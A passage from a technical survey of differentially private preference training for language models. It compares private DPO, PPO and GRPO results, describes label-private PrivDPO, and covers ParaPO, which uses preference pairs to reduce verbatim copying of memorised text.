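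Post-processing can help DPO too. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* trains simple reward models privately on clusters of similar preferences. A language model then writes several responses to each public prompt, and one of the private reward models picks the best and worst as a new pair. Ordinary DPO can train on these pairs without adding more noise. With an $\varepsilon$ of 2, a Pythia-2.8B model trained this way had a win rate of 56.48% on Anthropic's HH data, compared with 37.02% for a model trained on the real pairs. Privacy noise can't explain an improvement, so the synthetic responses were probably better than the originals.

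### The cost of private training

Wu and colleagues tested private PPO on two tasks. For film reviews, they used a public sentiment classifier as the reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a reward model on human preferences. The table gives average rewards, which are comparable only within a task.

| Task and model | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 Medium | 2.39 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.45 |
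| Reviews, GPT-2 Large | 0.71 | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 Medium | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.76 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | 0.40 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

Privacy reduced performance much more on summaries than on reviews. At an $\varepsilon$ of 4, PPO improved GPT-2 Large by 0.54 over supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.95 without privacy. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, PPO left the model worse than fine-tuning alone had. Some of the gap on reviews may come from the amount of data, since the private runs used half the training set in each stage and the non-private runs used all of it in both. These results also include the effect of protecting the PPO prompts. Protecting only the preference pairs would require noise in fewer stages and might reduce performance less.

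DPO did poorly when Jiang and colleagues trained it with DP-SGD. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HH with an $\varepsilon$ of 16, a very weak privacy guarantee. The model ranked 55% of test pairs correctly, against 64% without privacy, and the loss fell only from 0.693 to 0.688. Changing the clipping length from 0.1 to 100 didn't clearly help, and training took six times as long as ordinary DPO.

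*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared private DPO with private PPO and found DPO slightly ahead in most settings. With the best optimiser and an $\varepsilon$ of 3, Llama-8B scored 1.881 with DPO and 1.845 with PPO. But that DPO score was higher than the score without privacy (1.873), and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 gave a lower score (1.493) than an $\varepsilon$ of 0 (1.598), at which a model can't learn anything from the data. Stronger privacy would normally lower scores, so the small differences between the methods are poor evidence that DPO copes better with noise.

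Zhao and colleagues studied GRPO with automatically checked answers. This setup has no reward model to protect, and the policy trains directly on the private problems, so the noise must be added to the policy updates. Their method, DP-GRPO, combines the gradients from all eight responses to a problem and clips the result once. Clipping each response separately would let one problem contribute eight times as much, which would require more noise.

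If DP-GRPO normalised rewards across the whole batch instead of within each problem's group, one problem could change the gradients of the others, and the privacy guarantee would fail. A private version of PPO would need to avoid the same problem when normalising advantages, a step that helped in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with LoRA and an $\varepsilon$ of 8:

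| Benchmark | Before training | DP-GRPO | Share of the non-private gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.06% | 51.57% | 85% |
| GSM8K | 70.74% | 74.34% | 90% |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.75% | 71.46% | 45% |

A control without the reward signal stayed close to the starting model, so the gains came from the rewards. About half of the gain on MATH came from putting answers in the required format. The shares for the two maths benchmarks are rough, because each comes from a single non-private run with different settings. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 1 reduced the MATH score by at most 1.2 points, which is encouraging because the privacy guarantee is much more meaningful at that value.

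With the same privacy budget, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions produced no measurable gain on either maths benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, where the stored answers were only four tokens long, it matched DP-GRPO. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in a long solution, most of the clipped gradient goes to the working, leaving little for the answer. Private DPO may have a similar problem with long responses, but nobody appears to have tested this.

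### Protecting only the label

If the prompts and responses are public, a developer can protect the labels much more easily, for example by flipping some of them at random before training. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the developer flips about 27% of them. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) calls the result a label-private dataset. Because post-processing preserves the privacy guarantee, the developer can then train a reward model or a DPO policy on this dataset without adding more noise. PPO therefore loses its structural advantage when only the labels are private.

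Random flips bias DPO's updates, however. Jiang and colleagues avoid this with a method called PrivDPO. DPO's gradient for a pair always lies along the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Swapping the label changes only how far the update goes along that line, and in which direction. If $\psi = \sigma(-u)$ is DPO's usual weight on the pair, PrivDPO replaces it with

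$$\tilde\psi = \begin{cases} \psi + \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} \\[2ex] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} \end{cases}$$

For the trained toy pair, $\psi$ is 0.448. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the weight becomes 1.03 with probability 73% and -1.13 with probability 27%. The mean is still 0.448, so the updates are correct on average. With the opposite label, the same two updates would occur with the probabilities swapped, so an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 73% sure of the label.

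On HH, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ranked 63.6% of test pairs correctly with PrivDPO at an $\varepsilon$ of 1, compared with 60.3% with random flips and 64.8% with ordinary DPO. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, accuracy with PrivDPO fell to 59.4%. The attacker's memorisation advantage at this stricter setting was under one percentage point on all three datasets, compared with 7 to 10 points for ordinary DPO. The guarantee assumes one pass over the data, and each further pass adds another $\varepsilon$.

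Fine-tuning on only the chosen responses would reveal the labels before DPO begins. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tune equally on the chosen and rejected responses. This hides which response was chosen, but it also trains the model on the exact wording of the rejected one, so it would be a bad solution for private text.

PrivDPO should also work with TDPO1, where swapping the two responses also reverses the gradient's direction. It would not work with TDPO2 without changes, because the stop-gradient affects the two responses differently. This follows from the losses, and no published work appears to have tried either combination.

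### Using preference pairs to reduce copying

Preference training can also discourage a model from reproducing text it has already memorised. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) gave a model the openings of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most accurately. They had another model paraphrase each passage, then ran DPO with the paraphrase as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

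The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The web and book columns show how often the model's continuation closely matched the original. The creative-writing column gives the share of 11-token sequences that also appear in a large collection of training text. The last column shows how often the model could recite a famous text on request.

| Training | Web | Books | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
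|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the paraphrases | 31.9% | 11.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| ParaPO with random passages | 24.4% | 12.6% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| ParaPO with memorised passages | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |

Fine-tuning on the paraphrases alone reduced copying much less, so marking the original as rejected seems to matter. None of the test passages were in the training pairs, so the model had learned to avoid copying more generally. It also lost most of its ability to quote on request, and its score on school-level maths fell from 58.0% to 53.5%.

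*Punishing Memory, Rewarding Amnesia* (Jeong, 2025), a Princeton senior thesis, similarly used DPO to penalise memorised outputs from a fine-tuned model. Memorisation rates fell by an average of 88.46% across sampling temperatures, without a significant loss of performance.

This kind of training suppresses copying without erasing what the model has memorised. Another version of ParaPO uses a system prompt to specify whether the model may copy. With this version, Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, closely reproduced 7.6% of web passages when copying was forbidden and 16.1% when it was allowed. Anyone who controls the system prompt could recover much of the suppressed text.

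ParaPO was used on memorised pretraining text, but a developer could also apply it to memorised preference data. The paraphrases would have to leave out names, diagnoses and other identifying details. Otherwise DPO would train the model to prefer a reworded version of the same private information.
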